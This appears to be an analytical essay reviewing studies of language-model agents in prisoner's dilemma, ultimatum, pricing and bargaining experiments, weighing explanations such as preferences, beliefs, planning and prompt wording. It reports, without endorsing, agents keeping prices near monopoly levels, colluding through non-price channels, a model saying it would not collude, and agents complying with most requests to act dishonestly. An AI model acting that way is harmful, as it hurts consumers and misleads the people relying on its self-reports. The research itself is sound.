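Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, because Opus cooperated much more than the cheaper Haiku. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each at the rates in the table, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, which closes almost half the gap. This comparison is imperfect because a model that defects can provoke its opponent into defecting. Opponents' moves can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, since it almost never cooperated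 even with players who had just cooperated.

Cooperation rates also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Neither developer shows a consistent trend across all its models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

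Defection rose from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini. Affonso warns that a firm upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the actual increase is less than double. The warning is still sound, because a firm that keeps its prompt but changes its model could get a very different negotiator. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may not describe what firms use now.

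### Which strategy earns the most points

The best strategy over ten rounds depends on the opponent, so GPT-5 Nano's defections don't necessarily make it the payoff maximiser of the group, even though defecting always earns more in a single round. In the study's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move. The table shows one player's total over ten rounds.

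| Strategy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 32 | 9 |

Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns less than half as much as the best strategy. If a player thinks the three opponents are equally likely, always defecting earns 24.7 points on average and tit-for-tat with a final defection earns 24.3. Players with the same goal but slightly different beliefs about their opponents can therefore cooperate at very different rates, so the payoffs alone aren't enough to predict how often a player will cooperate.

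The prediction is clearer for the last round, when a player who wants points should defect because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, cooperating 56% of the time in round 9 and 57% in round 10. Opus's rates were well below 100% mostly because some opponents had been defecting and it usually copied them.

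Affonso thinks Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. The sample prompt in the paper also lists the points for each outcome without telling the model to earn as many as it can, so a model could treat the game as a test of fairness without disobeying its instructions. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal, which would have helped to check this, but didn't run that test at scale. However, GPT-4o still cooperated when Lu and colleagues explicitly told it to maximise its points.

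### Four explanations for one cooperative move

Suppose a firm wants its agent to earn as many points as possible in this game, and writes that in the prompt. The agent and its opponent have both cooperated for eight rounds, with two to go. The opponent is a program that always cooperates, so the agent could earn 10 more points by defecting twice. Instead it cooperates in round 9, which limits it to 8. There are at least four possible reasons:

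- *Different preferences*: the agent values each of its opponent's points at $w$ of its own. Cooperating in round 9 is worth $3+3w$ to it and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates if $w$ is above 2/3.
- *Wrong beliefs about the opponent*: the agent cares only about its own points but thinks there is a probability $p$ that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating now and defecting in the last round earns 8. Defecting now earns 5, followed by 1 if the opponent copies it and 5 if not, for an expected total of $10-4p$. It therefore cooperates if $p$ is above 1/2.
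- *Poor planning*: the agent wants points and knows that its opponent will keep cooperating, but it doesn't work out the totals. It repeats the move that has gone well for eight rounds.
- *Obedience to wording*: the prompt calls the opponent a "partner", and the agent treats this as a request to cooperate.

The firm can distinguish these by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agent starts to defect.

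| Change | Explanation it supports if the agent now defects |
|---|---|
| The opponent gets 3 points even if the agent defects | Different preferences |
| The prompt states that the opponent will always cooperate | Wrong beliefs |
| The prompt lists the total for each plan against each type of opponent | Poor planning |
| The prompt says "other player" instead of "partner" | Obedience to wording |

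The tests partly overlap. Knowing the opponent's rule also makes the arithmetic easier, so a poor planner might start to defect in the second test as well. An agent can have several of these problems at once, which is why Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and errors jointly.

This approach rules out fear of retaliation as an explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round, at least if the model understood that the game was ending. Poor planning also looks doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time, even though reasoning improved both models' performance in games that require thinking ahead. This evidence is indirect because neither model is Opus.

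The remaining explanations are preferences and wording. Opus used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words of its written reasoning, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. This fits a preference for fair outcomes, but Opus could also have chosen its move out of habit and then described it in terms of fairness. Explicitly instructing Opus to maximise its own points would be more informative.

### Offers that are too generous or too mean

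In the usual ultimatum game, the first player can propose any split of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the standard prediction is that the first offers almost nothing and the second accepts. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose splits of sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers also asked the models for the smallest share the responder should accept. The table gives averages across all conditions, as percentages of the total.

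| Model | Offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Every model offered, on average, more than the minimum it considered acceptable in the other role. Most of these models are small, and all but GPT-5 mini ran on an ordinary laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

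In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggested that training for politeness had made some models too generous. The revised abstract attributes the most generous offers to concern that the other player would refuse, so the explanation now rests on the models' beliefs rather than their preferences. But beliefs alone don't explain the most extreme cases. To make a payment as likely as possible, Mistral advised one user, who was playing against an AI, to offer $9 out of $10 and keep $1. An equal split would earn the user more than $1 on average if the other AI accepted it more than 20% of the time. Mistral's own acceptance threshold was about 47% of the total, so it would usually have accepted an equal split.

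The model's explanation suggests that it was trying to maximise the chance of receiving something instead of the expected amount. The user presumably wanted money, but the prompt only described the game and asked, "How much should I propose and why?" Without a stated goal, the model adopted one that few users would choose.

With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when advising a person. A model might reasonably think that it has no use for money, so the 92% offer may reflect a preference that doesn't matter when it works for someone else. The answer form could also have confused the model. The prompt said there was "$10 to distribute", and the form used "distribute" for the other player's share, so a model might have entered the whole sum there. Renaming the field would be an easy way to check, although the model offered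 much less on the same form when advising people.

#### When the textbook answer loses money

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed a person would refuse any offer below 25%, so a proposer could keep at most 75%. When advising one person on an offer to another, GPT-5 mini gave up about 92% of the attainable payoff, and Gemma gave up all of it.

The researchers interpret such losses as a sign that models prioritise acceptance over payoffs. For these two models, the opposite is true. GPT-5 mini offered only about 3%, which is close to the equilibrium prediction but would be refused under the 25% assumption, leaving the proposer with nothing. The textbook offer suits an opponent who cares only about money, and most people aren't like that. The likely problem is a wrong belief about the opponent, even though the offer looks more rational than an equal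 split. The exact loss depends on the 25% cut-off, since real people don't all refuse at the same point.

In a *dictator game*, the other player has to accept whatever split the first one chooses, so comparing it with the ultimatum game can separate generosity from fear of refusal. If a model gives away 20% in the dictator game and 45% in the ultimatum game, the 20% looks like generosity and the extra 25 percentage points look like an attempt to avoid refusal. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten leading models in both games and found strategic behaviour in only five.

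### High prices and the fear of price wars

In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, both prompts asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion. The GPT-4 agents kept prices above the one-period equilibrium of 1.47, which may be what the firms wanted, since high prices usually earn both firms more.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test of the more profit-focused prompt with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Prices averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods, much closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the equilibrium. If poor planning had caused the high prices, a more capable model should have lowered them.

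Fish and colleagues found better evidence for an explanation based on beliefs. After each period, the GPT-4 agents wrote down plans for the next one. The researchers returned finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When the inserted sentence recommended undercutting, prices were 0.038 lower. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

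The effects are small compared with the gap between the agents' prices and the equilibrium. The agents also rarely wrote about price wars unprompted, mentioning them in 239 of 88,419 sentences. Fear of retaliation is therefore probably one of several causes.

#### Was the fear justified?

Fish and colleagues measured how agents responded to each other's price changes. With the profit-focused prompt, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other lowered its next price by about 0.01. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so the response to a permanent cut would grow over time to about a fifth of the cut.

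That response seems too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.65. By these estimates, the other would gradually lower its price to about 1.87. The demand formula then gives the firm that cut its price first a profit of 39 per period, up from 34. An agent that kept its price at 1.92 for fear of a price war would be wrong about how its opponent would respond.

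But the estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a much stronger response. An experiment could test this by forcing one agent to undercut the other and recording what the other does.

In 12 further runs, Fish and colleagues took the prompt that mentions undercutting and added an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit. A sufficiently impatient firm should undercut, because it gains now and suffers any retaliation later. But prices averaged 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without the instruction. High prices could still have been sensible, because the prompt didn't say how strongly to prefer early profit. However, the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as before, so the instruction may have unintentionally made the agents think more about the future.

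The researchers also paired an agent given the profit-focused prompt with one given the original prompt about undercutting. The profit-focused agent charged more and earned less than its rival. A firm that chose the prompt that stressed profit more strongly would have chosen the wrong one for this market.

A seller can't find out how its agent will set prices just by asking it. Fish and colleagues show an October 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT, asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, answered that it wouldn't. A seller could rely on that answer in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level.

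### Bargaining, shopping and selling for other people

When a person writes an agent's instructions, its behaviour also depends on how well she describes what she wants. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers that negotiated on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. The paper reports that the outcome depended on who had written an agent's instructions at least as much as on shared information or code, and often more.

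The abstract quoted in *Agentic interactions*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objectives. For example, suppose a buyer wants to pay as little as possible and never more than $100, but writes only "I can pay up to $100." Her agent buys at $95 from a seller who would have accepted $70. The agent may have followed the words exactly, or it may have misjudged how low the seller would go. If she adds "pay as little as possible" and the agent then gets the price down to $75, the wording was probably at fault. If it still pays $95, she could tell it the seller's minimum to correct any misjudgment.

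Models may also concede too much in bargaining. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with language models and statistical agents in the same games, and found that the language models tended to make concessions. As in the ultimatum game, these could come from a preference for agreement or from overestimating the risk of refusal. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that studies of fully autonomous negotiators ignore how much control the user keeps. If the model only advises her, she can reject an unnecessary concession before it is offered.

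Shopping agents built on different models can choose different products even when there is no opponent to bargain with. Affonso cites tests by Allouah and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness tracker, in 45% of purchases, while GPT-5.1 chose it in only 6%. These figures alone don't show which model served shoppers better. But a seller's market share could change sharply when a popular shopping service switches models, even if shoppers' tastes stay the same.

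Agents may also coordinate in ways that simple pricing experiments exclude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, in which models colluded by communicating through channels other than prices. Such channels could therefore make the pricing problem worse.

Obedience can also lead an agent to pursue its user's payoff further than a person would. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people. An economist who assumed that an agent would do whatever earned its user the most money might predict the behaviour of these agents more accurately than that of human employees. But the assumption could fail if the user told the agent to be honest.
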